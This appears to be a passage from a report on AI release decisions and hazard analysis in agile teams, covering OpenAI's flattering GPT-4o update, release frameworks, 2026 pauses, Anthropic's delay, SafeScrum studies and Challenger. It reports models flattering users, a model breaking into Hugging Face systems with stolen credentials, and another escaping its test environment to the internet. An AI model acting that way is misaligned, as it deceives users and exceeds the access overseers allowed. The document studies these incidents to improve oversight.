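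Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who got it seemed to like it. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. The release process had no test for flattery, although some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

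The remaining check came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what staff call "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name flattery, and several worried more about its tone and style. The people in charge had good numbers and only a vague unease against them, and they launched the model. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call". It noticed the problem by the Sunday, changed the model's instructions that night, and on the Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

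Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, for a more specific reason than a general preference for human judgement. Flattery pleases people, so a test of whether users liked the model was bound to favour a flattering one. User approval had also helped to train the model. The shop has a similar problem detecting double refunds. Someone who had drawn a control structure for the update might have noticed that training and release relied on the same feedback, though that is easy to say afterwards.

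OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline, so this case supports only the end of the shop's story, in which people use the tests they have in place of the missing ones and those who want to launch decide. The account does suggest that OpenAI released updates often. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

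The company promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. It also added flattery tests to its release process, planned optional early trials for volunteers in some cases, and concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The promise about blocking matters most because, under the old practice, a tester with doubts had to produce evidence strong enough to outweigh the metrics.

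### Release rules and the rival clause

Frontier AI companies have written release rules so that a launch date alone doesn't settle such questions. OpenAI's rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The company tests each model for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as hacking. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI will not deploy it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still bases its handling of the most serious risks on this framework.

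OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. This is better than the shop's arrangement, because people outside the product team examine the risk and record their advice. But executives who are responsible for the company's growth still make the final decision. The process also had no effect on the flattering update, because flattery isn't one of the dangerous abilities that the framework covers.

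According to The Decoder, the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under its stated conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the overall danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't add much to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

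There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival has already made a dangerous ability widely available, a careful company that holds back its own model reduces the danger very little, and may even push customers towards the less careful product. If a rule ignored this, the company might rewrite it the first time it was put to a real test.

The clause applies when release pressure is strongest. A rival's launch makes managers want to hurry, and under the clause it also permits them to lower their safety standards. The clause's conditions help, but applying them takes knowledge that the companies don't seem to have. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports OpenAI's statement that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. If so, OpenAI would struggle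 to show that a rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. According to the article, OpenAI would prefer shared standards, so that companies don't fall behind by taking more precautions.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter describing every company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development, but left open whether to use them now. The blogger thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

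Companies can also weaken a safety rule before it conflicts with a release date. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its first release rules in September 2023, it sorted models into safety levels and promised to define each level before reaching the one below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not defined level 4 in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that its current policy includes thresholds for level 4. Obsolete accepted that the thresholds existed but noted that the detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise were missing.

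Anthropic documented the change openly, in a marked-up file linked from its website. Defenders of these policies, such as Karnofsky (2024) in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, see them as early drafts that companies ought to revise. Still, a reader of the 2023 policy would have expected the missing definition to delay a release, and by the time the release came the requirement no longer existed. A version history does not show whether a revision adds or drops a safeguard, so outsiders have to compare the texts.

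### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, safety rules delayed the schedule several times. While OpenAI was testing a model's hacking skills that July, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the Critical level for hacking. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra until the work could meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported.

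This case comes closest in the record to a release rule working as written. The framework required safeguards during development for a Critical model, and work stopped when OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might be one. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays.

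The new monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Automated investigators review suspicious activity, and the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the flattering update launched because nobody could prove that something was wrong.

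But the rule wasn't the only influence on the Astra decision, which came weeks after a break-in that had already embarrassed OpenAI. The company was also rewriting the rule while applying it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI as admitting that its safety rulebook was out of date.

Another accident caused the next stop. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting and got limited internet access, which its test environment was supposed to prevent. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

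On 28 September OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a television station's report on the year's incidents, adds OpenAI's explanation that it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Seventeen months earlier, testers' doubts had not stopped OpenAI from releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The available accounts don't show why it acted differently this time. The promise to take such doubts seriously may have made the difference. It is at least as likely that the Hugging Face break-in did, or that the researchers could point to models doing forbidden things, a far more concrete complaint than a strange tone.

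On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that a lab should have to write structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. For now OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each more capable generation of models behaves in ways that are hard to predict. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include checking training tasks for loopholes, attacking test environments to find weak points, keeping records that a model can't alter, and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work has to stop. The guidelines don't cover the use of models by staff or the public.

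OpenAI filled part of that gap in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's life from training to public release. The company now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI concedes that these measures slow its releases, but argues that they let it proceed with more confidence.

Unlike the shop, OpenAI now does some of the analysis before a model is finished. If a team must write its safety argument before a training run can continue, it can't drop that work when the model is late. Reviewing each stage also helps the team find problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. The weak point is the content of the documents, because most of the September guidelines guard against dangers that OpenAI had recently run into. A safety case that rests on those alone would miss the new dangers that a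 hazard analysis is meant to find.

The coming year should show whether the reviewers will say no when a launch is close. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that the major labs already test their models before release, but that this doesn't mean failing a test has consequences. In a November 2026 lawsuit, California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and the state counted 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

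### Anthropic's delay

OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, but on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a delay that he said no incident had prompted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that commercial competition drives companies into a race to the bottom, but that a company can also start a race in the other direction. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is one chief executive's impression, and new recruits have reasons to tell their employer what it likes to hear, but a company that loses good engineers over its safety record has a reason to slow down.

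Anthropic had planned to begin the first stage of training its next model in November but put it off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could work on the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI, reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

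If the shop had postponed its launch by six weeks but left everyone on their usual work, it would still not have the analysis in January.

Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this, because outsiders never saw the original November date and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. It notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic also kept releasing products quickly, with new versions of Claude on 22 September and 9 November. The newsletter does accept that something was delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

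The delay therefore affected the start of a training run, which customers never see, though it will presumably make the product later too. Anthropic has also held up general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve, and Amodei has said that the company lost much of its lead over rivals by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. But on the evidence so far, Anthropic has been readier to delay models it hasn't started to train than products it is about to sell. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though some funds had to buy them because a stock index was adding the company at the same time.

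The other new rule is that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, could check some of this, and the White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to admit them. thezvi reports that evaluators so far have less access than employees, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

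Anthropic's two-week wait avoids the flaw in the shop's plan because it starts when the model is ready. If the shop had promised to launch no sooner than 20 working days after the new model arrived, a model that came 12 days late would have delayed the launch by 12 days without shortening the analysis. Product teams seldom make such a promise, probably because it makes advertising awkward to book. Anthropic's wait limits only its own research, so a model can still reach customers within the two weeks.

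*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of these delays using results from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI could improve once it does its own research. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. If developers keep to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

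Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both estimates come from one forecasting model, their rough agreement is little evidence that it is right, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

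These estimates concern when dangerous AI will arrive. The six weeks give safety staff 30 working days, 50% more than originally planned, and more than 100 extra people will have that time to look for faults before training starts. The forecasts don't cover how much they will find. In January, Anthropic's own managers will have to decide whether the work is finished, with a model ready to train and rivals a few months away at most.

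## Can hazard analysis fit into agile development?

A hazard analysis describes one version of a system. When the shop's team writes that the order record can be up to an hour old, the statement is true until somebody changes the copying schedule. Engineers who build aircraft can accept this because they settle most of the design early and change it slowly afterwards. An agile team changes both the design and the requirements every few weeks, so an analysis that was accurate in May may be out of date by August.

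Developers of safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure could injure someone, faced this problem long before chatbots. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2013), in *Safety standards and Scrum*, explain that the usual safety standards assume a project planned step by step from the start, which makes changing requirements hard to handle. Scrum, a common form of agile development, handles such changes well but doesn't suit safety-critical software without modification. Wang (2018), in *System-theoretic safety analysis in agile software development*, attributes the difficulty mainly to the safety analysis, which needs a stable architecture, while the architecture of an agile project keeps changing. *Challenges in Flexible Safety-Critical Software Development*, based on interviews with engineers at four companies in four industries, also links more frequent software changes to higher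 certification costs.

Retraining or replacing an AI product's model, or rewording its instructions, can also change the product's behaviour without changing its control structure. How much of the analysis then goes out of date depends on how the safeguards work. Suppose the shop's supplier switches to a model that accepts more false claims from customers, and the FMEA occurrence score for false refunds rises from 5 to 8. If the shop's software blocks every refund until it has found the order, the detection score stays at 2 and the risk priority number is 6 × 8 × 2 = 96, still under the threshold of 125. Even the maximum occurrence score would raise it only to 120. But if the order lookup is a line in the assistant's instructions, the new model may also skip the lookup, so the detection score goes back to 7 and the risk priority number is 6 × 8 × 7 = 336.

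After a model change, the team has to recheck the safeguards that rely on the model behaving well, but can mostly leave alone those enforced by ordinary software. This is a good reason to prefer software safeguards, even when adding a line to the model's instructions is quicker.

### A hazard analysis that froze

In *Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software*, Heeager and Nielsen (2020) studied a large Danish pharmaceutical company that ran agile and plan-driven development side by side without joining them. Over almost two years, they held 27 interviews, sat in on meetings and read the project's documents. More than 100 people were developing a medical device that needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The project moved through fixed phases, but the software team, which grew to 30 people, adopted Scrum and settled on two-week sprints.

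The company did its hazard analysis at the beginning, turned the results into device requirements, and froze them. It kept its documents in a strict hierarchy. The hazard analysis was near the top, where any change needed slow approval from several stakeholders. The detailed software design was near the bottom, so the developers could revise it every sprint while the analysis stayed the same.

The team wrote most of the safety documents to satisfy the regulator, and few people read them. They discussed safety problems at the daily meeting or just afterwards. Some early requirements were vague or contradicted each other, and the software team had to push hard to get them rewritten because managers didn't see how bad they were.

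Developers were also supposed to test each piece of software within the sprint, but they often put this off to write new functions, which managers wanted to show to senior colleagues in the latest prototype. One developer said, "the release is scheduled soon, so the time for testing is shortened". The errors then turned up in tests of the whole device, when the rules required a formal procedure for each correction.

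Staff blamed the regulations for much of this. But the FDA recommends the phased model that the company used and doesn't require it, so the company's own habits must have contributed. It was also the company's first big software project, and nobody with enough knowledge and authority acted as product owner, the person who decides what the team builds next. An experienced software company might have had fewer problems under the same rules.

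### A separate backlog for safety

Practitioners mostly agree that hazard analysis should be kept up to date as a project develops. *Integration of Software Safety Assurance Principles with an Agile Development Method* (Doss, 2016), a master's thesis at the University of York, reports a questionnaire answered by 31 people. Most had worked on safety-critical systems, and most had used agile methods. Twenty-nine agreed that hazard analysis must continue throughout a project, and 29 rejected the idea that a team can define its safety requirements once and leave them unchanged. Twenty-five thought that agile methods and safety-critical development can be combined.

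They were more concerned about deadlines. When Doss asked which features of agile work could conflict with safety, 13 people chose letting requirements evolve while the timescale stays fixed, the most common answer, and ten chose frequent delivery. Nobody chose early and frequent testing, which 29 of the 31 thought could help.

Of the 31 respondents, 14 said projects find safety problems early, 12 said they don't and five took neither side. Doss's summary gives the share who saw late discovery as 50%, and later work has repeated that figure, but 12 of 31 is 39%. The survey is small, and Doss had trouble finding people who knew both fields. People who know both have probably found some way to combine them, which would make the sample more optimistic than the industry.

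SafeScrum, developed by researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and the university NTNU, is the best-known attempt to adapt Scrum to safety standards. Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018) describe its routine in *Agile practices when developing safety systems*. The team keeps safety requirements in a separate backlog, or at least tags them, so they don't get lost among the features. A safety manager helps prioritize the work. At the daily meeting, each developer covers yesterday's work, today's plan and any obstacles, as in ordinary Scrum, and also says whether the finished work affects safety. If it does, those with the relevant knowledge stay after the meeting to resolve the issue. If they can't, they ask a safety expert, and then the outside assessor. Someone must also follow up when a developer answers "I'm not sure."

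Teams can write the items in the safety backlog as short cards. *Safety Stories* defines a safety story as a user story, the agile form of a requirement, that includes at least one safety requirement. SafeScrum's practices also include hazard stories. The shop might write "the assistant refunds an order that the website has already refunded" on a hazard card and "the payment system rejects a second refund on the same order" on a safety card. *Agile Safety Analysis* (2016) proposes finding hazards by going through the user stories with a ready-made list of common hazards and then applying FMEA, which its authors chose because it is simple and quick.

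Before making a change that seems to affect the agreed safety requirements, a SafeScrum team does a change impact analysis to work out what else the change would affect. The team collects the evidence in an agile safety case, which it builds throughout the project. Doss suggests that if a sprint review is too short to judge whether a solution is safe, the team should schedule a proper review in the next sprint and, ideally, build nothing more on that solution until then.

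SafeScrum slows teams down somewhat. They integrate their software in steps instead of continuously, because an assessor may have to review the result, and they can't ship as often as an ordinary team. Myklebust and colleagues base their judgements of the method largely on their own experience, discussions with experts and earlier surveys, and two of them helped to invent it. Their paper explains well how to organise the work but gives little evidence of how many hazards the work finds.

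### STPA inside each sprint

S-Scrum, a variant that Wang and a colleague at the University of Stuttgart proposed in 2016, goes further by repeating the hazard analysis in every sprint. They chose STPA for the analysis because a team can start it from a rough, high-level design and refine it as the design grows. In *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems*, Wang, Ramadani and Wagner (2017) tested S-Scrum in a student project that ran from March 2016 to March 2017. Fourteen students, each with 400 planned hours, built a smart home with a coffee machine, an alarm light, automatic parking, a door opener and a smoke detector.

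Each sprint lasted three weeks. For the first five, the students followed ordinary Scrum to get used to the work. In sprints 6 and 7, a researcher acting as safety expert ran STPA twice per sprint and put the resulting requirements into a safety backlog. Thirteen students then filled in a questionnaire about how agile the process was. Five of them gave interviews, as did the Scrum Master, who guides the team's process. The researchers changed the process in response and tried the new version from sprint 10 onwards. In the final sprint, they interviewed a Scrum Master and a product owner from EPLAN, a German company, for two hours.

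In sprint 6, the analysis identified six software hazards and produced 15 safety requirements. The team dealt with three of the hazards and accepted 14 of the requirements. In sprint 7, the analysis identified ten hazards and produced 24 requirements, and the team dealt with six of the hazards and accepted 23 of the requirements. Hardware limits ruled out the remaining requirement in each sprint. S-Scrum scored slightly worse than ordinary Scrum on most of the 15 agility measures and very badly on one, the timing of planning. The researchers judged this acceptable because most scores stayed above the middle of the five-point scale.

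The interviews produced six complaints. The changes, and what the people from EPLAN said about the same problems, were as follows.

| Problem in the student project | Change to the process | Experience at EPLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers put new functions ahead of safety requirements | One team member becomes the internal safety expert, working with an external one | Little conflict, because there are few such requirements and the product owner decides |
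| Developers and the safety expert seldom talked, and the documents confused people | Weekly safety meeting and clearer safety stories | Experts attend a technical meeting before each sprint and can join the daily ones |
| Safety requirements came too late to affect design and tests | Pre-planning meeting for the safety experts and product owner | A familiar problem; the team decides whether to act on such requirements |
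| Sprint planning covered safety poorly | A written safety plan based on the STPA | A regular slot for discussing the next sprint's tasks |
| Planning for safety began too late | Begin one week before the sprint planning meeting | The team prepares the next sprint during the current one |
| Nobody could tell when a safety requirement was finished | Test criteria in the form "given, when, then" | The same preparation helps people agree on criteria |

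For the shop, a criterion of the last kind might be "Given an order that the website has already refunded, when the customer asks for a refund in the chat, then no money leaves the account." A tester can check that in a minute, unlike "refunds must be safe".

Three of the six complaints are about timing and have the same cause. The team couldn't choose its safety requirements until it knew which functions it would build, but it chose those functions at the meeting where it was supposed to start building them. Meeting a week earlier to choose the functions fixes this without any extra analysis.

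Wang and colleagues report that, after the changes, safety improved in general and agility stayed at a good level, apart from a slight drop in the score for technical design, where the internal expert now did much of the joint work. The team found fewer safety requirements in sprint 10 than in sprint 7 because the new internal expert was still learning STPA and the team ran the analysis once instead of twice. The numbers rose again in sprint 11. The safety results are all counts of hazards and requirements, which may rise simply because the product gets bigger. The researchers also collected no safety data during the first five sprints, so it is unclear how many of the hazards an ordinary Scrum team would have noticed anyway.

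The students' position was also unusual because one of the researchers was both their product owner and their safety expert, and the researchers had some power over grades. Only eight students answered the second questionnaire. EPLAN's staff discussed the method but didn't try it, and one of them said that making a team member into a safety expert raises questions about training, responsibility and that person's career. The study shows that a team can run STPA every three weeks if somebody else does most of the analysis. It doesn't report how many hours this took, which a product manager would want to know first.

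### What a repeat analysis costs

*Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* describes SafetyScrum, a process that Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser developed at the University of Notre Dame while building software that controls several small drones at once. Their first hazard analysis involved six people and took about 80 person-hours. When the city's emergency services wanted to use the drones in river rescues, six people analyzed the new use in about two and a half hours, or 15 person-hours, about a fifth of the time the first analysis took. They listed 66 possible hazards, assigned most of them to pre-flight checklists or to outsiders such as the police, and kept 12 to deal with over three sprints.

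Finding the hazards also took less effort than the rest of the work. The three sprints contained 42 points of development and 48 points of testing, in the relative units that agile teams use to estimate effort.

The project also checks for new hazards at the start of each sprint, and one of its examples shows why checking only the new feature isn't enough. The rescuers asked to launch drones from a boat. Launching is fairly easy, but the software already had a "return to launch" command that sent a drone back to its starting coordinates. By then the boat would probably have moved, and the drone would come down in the river. Even if the boat stayed put, small errors in the satellite position could land the drone on someone. The command had been safe on dry land, but the team changed it so that drones return to a chosen point on the bank.

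At the end of each sprint, a "safety master" leads a review of whether the product is safe to use. If a feature is ready before its safety requirements, the project carries what Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser call safety debt, and the team records it and limits how people can use the product. For example, the drones could fly together before the team trusted the collision avoidance, but only on routes that didn't cross. Until the payment team blocks duplicates, the shop could similarly hold every refund for an hour.

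The team missed some hazards in its meetings. When a new operator took manual control of a drone with the throttle in the lowest position, it dropped 30 metres and broke, although the software had worked in many earlier flights. In the first rescue sprint, the team's check found nothing new, but a visit to the river showed that the launch area was so narrow that a drone could land on the edge and topple in. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser developed the process on their own project and had no comparison team, so the hours they report are a single data point, though most research in this field offers less.

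Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues (2018), in *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development*, held a workshop for experts from six large Swedish companies and then searched the research up to 2017. Of the 34 relevant papers they found, the earliest were very positive about agile methods, and later ones focused increasingly on difficulties. The two most common difficulties, each in nine papers, were the heavy focus on documents and deciding how much to plan in advance. Agile teams have to choose how much analysis to do at the start of a project and how much during the sprints, but very few papers compared the two or tried to move work from one to the other.

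The companies most wanted help with things that outlast a single project, such as tools that show which parts of a product depend on each other and link each requirement to the code. They complained that too many layers of requirements made it impossible to keep the safety requirements up to date. The Danish company had the same trouble with its hierarchy of documents.

### Trials with AI teams

Nobody seems to have published a trial since 2024 in which an AI product team did its own hazard analysis as part of its sprints. The nearest work is the STPA study of three AI systems by Rismani and colleagues, in which a researcher, not a product team, did the analysis. Researchers know that STPA can find hazards in AI systems and that students working with an expert can repeat it every few weeks, but nobody seems to have tested repeating it that often on an AI system.

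Research on agile methods for machine learning has focused on the difficulty of fitting experiments into fixed sprints rather than on hazard analysis. *Agile Management for Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 27 papers and finds many more proposed methods than tests of them. It leaves open how to bring ethical questions into sprints. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) also notes that agile processes rarely include such questions.

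The advice to AI companies is mostly to start small. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single serious threat, then repeat the analysis after adding safeguards, reusing parts of the first version. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on AI agents, recommends keeping FMEA for single tool calls and handoffs between agents, but warns that showing each step is safe doesn't show that the whole chain of actions is safe. In the shop example, the order lookup and the payment can each pass every test and the customer can still be paid twice.

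SafeScrum's researchers have also moved towards AI. Their open-access 2025 book, *The AI Act and The Agile Safety Plan*, explains how to write a safety plan for the high-risk systems that the European Union's AI law covers. The book is for people who have to comply, so it barely addresses whether other teams would find the time to write one.

### One quarter at the shop

Whether the time exists is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose six engineers look after the refund assistant. Each works 40 hours a week, so in a 13-week quarter they have 6 × 40 × 13 = 3,120 hours. They release a new version every week, and a full hazard analysis takes 40 person-hours. (All these numbers are invented.)

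If the team did a full analysis for every release, it would spend 13 × 40 = 520 hours a quarter, or 17% of its time. That would occupy one engineer full-time, and a product manager would be unlikely to agree to it. Hong and colleagues have this sort of burden in mind when they cite the finding that STPA takes too long for rapid development.

But most weekly releases change nothing that the analysis depends on. So the team could do one full analysis per quarter and spend half an hour on each release checking for relevant changes. If it finds any, it does a six-hour review of the affected parts. With three such reviews, the total for the quarter is 40 + 6.5 + 18 = 64.5 hours, or 2%.

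| Plan for the quarter | Hours | Share of 3,120 |
|---|---|---|
| Full analysis for each of 13 releases | 520 | 17% |
| One full analysis, 13 screenings, three partial reviews | 64.5 | 2% |
| The same, but all 13 releases need a partial review | 124.5 | 4% |
| One full analysis and three reviews at the drone project's hours (80 and 15), with 13 screenings | 131.5 | 4% |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the guesses. Even if every release needs a review, or the hours are as high as they were for the drones, the analysis takes 4% of the team's time. If only three releases need a review next quarter, the team can keep the old analysis up to date in 24.5 hours, less than 1% of its time. But it couldn't repeat the analysis of a very large system every week. Leveson and Thomas describe a factory analysis that took about 300 person-hours, which would add up to 3,900 hours a quarter, more than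 the team has.

The table doesn't show all the effort involved. The six engineers can't do the analysis well without a support agent and someone from finance, whose hours come out of other budgets. The 40 hours also fall within a single two-week sprint, taking about 8% of the team's 480 hours and a larger share of the time of whichever engineer knows the database best. And the table covers only the search for hazards, not the time needed to fix any the team finds, such as the double refund.

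### What should trigger a review

The low-effort plan works only if the half-hour screening catches the releases that matter, so the team needs a list of changes that always lead to a partial review. *Beyond Component Testing* recommends formal control of changes to model versions and tool-call formats. The drone project adds changes in where and how a product is used. For the refund assistant, the list might look like this.

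| Change | What may no longer be true |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new tool or a higher refund limit | Which actions are unsafe, and how much a mistake costs |
| The supplier replaces the model, or the team retrains one | That the assistant follows its instructions as it used to |
| New instructions about when to pay or when to ask a person | The conditions under which a refund is safe |
| Data comes from a new source, in a new format or less often | What the assistant knows about an order |
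| Another team alters the checkout, the database or the payment system | The causes that lie outside the assistant |
| The shop adds a country, a language or a new group of customers | How people use the chat |
| Someone drops or changes a human check | That the accountant would notice a bad refund |
| A wrong payment, a near miss or a run of complaints | Whatever the analysis treated as unlikely or impossible |

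Suppose the supplier releases a new model in week 4, and the shop raises the refund limit from £50 to £100 in week 7 and opens the chat to customers in Ireland in week 11. Each of these changes leads to a review. In week 4, three people might spend two hours each on the safeguards that depend on the model, and rerun the refund conversations. They don't need to redraw the control structure. A new greeting in week 5 needs only half an hour.

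A team that screened changes by asking "Is this change dangerous?" would have let the boat launch through, because launching from a boat is fairly easy. A better question is "Does this change make anything the product already does unsafe?"

A trigger list fails most obviously when nobody tells the team about a change. If the supplier swaps the model without notice, or the database team starts copying payment records once a night, the assistant's team has no release to screen. The shop can ask its supplier for a fixed version and the database team to warn the assistant's team of changes. It can also run the same 50 refund conversations every morning and look for different answers. That would only catch the change of model, because a test on invented orders won't show that the real records are 12 hours old.

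Sometimes an accident happens without any change to the product, as when the drone crashed because a new person held the controls. The shop could have a similar problem if a post on a money-saving forum explained that anyone who cancels on the website and then asks the assistant for a refund gets paid twice. The list includes complaints and near misses for this reason, but customers who profit from a fault don't complain, so the team needs the accountant to compare refunds with orders more than once a month.

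Small changes can also add up. If the shop raises the refund limit by £5 a week, somebody will say each time that £5 isn't worth a six-hour review. After 13 weeks, a £50 limit will have become £115. The team can avoid this by comparing each release with the last version it analysed, not the previous week's.

The answer also depends on who gives it. An engineer who has never heard of the hourly copy can't see that a faster checkout makes double refunds easier, and will answer no in good faith. Another engineer may know about the copy but also know that a yes means finding three people for two hours in the week before a launch, while nobody ever checks a no. SafeScrum's rule that somebody follows up every "not sure" helps when engineers don't know enough to answer. For engineers who have a reason to avoid a yes, the shop could pick four of the quarter's no answers at random and have an engineer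 from the payment team screen those releases again, which would take two hours.

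## How do informal norms weaken formal analysis?

An engineer who answers no to the screening question just to avoid a review before a launch breaks a written rule. The launch goes ahead, colleagues are grateful and nobody mentions it again. People instead follow the team's unwritten rule that a good engineer doesn't hold things up.

Safety culture is the shared habits that determine how an organisation handles danger when rules and targets conflict. Managers can influence it but can't impose it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), warn against treating culture like an operating system that can be installed. A good culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but they argue that the decision will stand only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to accept a short-term loss.

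Bad habits can also defeat an organisation that already does formal analysis. The best-documented example is NASA.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had known for years that gas was eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in those joints. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the continued flights to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety norm because nothing has yet gone wrong.

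When engineers first found damage to the O-ring seals, they tested the seals, thought they understood the cause and accepted the damage. The next launch went well. A few launches later the damage came back, but a second O-ring held. Retro Report's *lessons from the challenger tragedy* recounts that NASA then waived its requirements for the O-rings instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers also added heat-resistant putty, and that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

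Vaughan explains why the warnings didn't look like warnings at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the worst damage happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected it again. Eventually the damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The same could happen at the refund shop. The accountant might find duplicate refunds in March, find none in April, and blame a website outage when they return in May. By autumn, the shop might budget for duplicates as a normal expense.

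NASA had a formal check that should have caught the erosion problem. Before each launch, engineers had to defend their risk assessments in a four-level review that was adversarial and open to all. But the upper levels relied on analysis from the project groups below them, so they mostly passed the groups' conclusions upwards. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, but the people responsible for oversight had no independent way to judge how serious it was. NASA's safety staff couldn't run their own tests.

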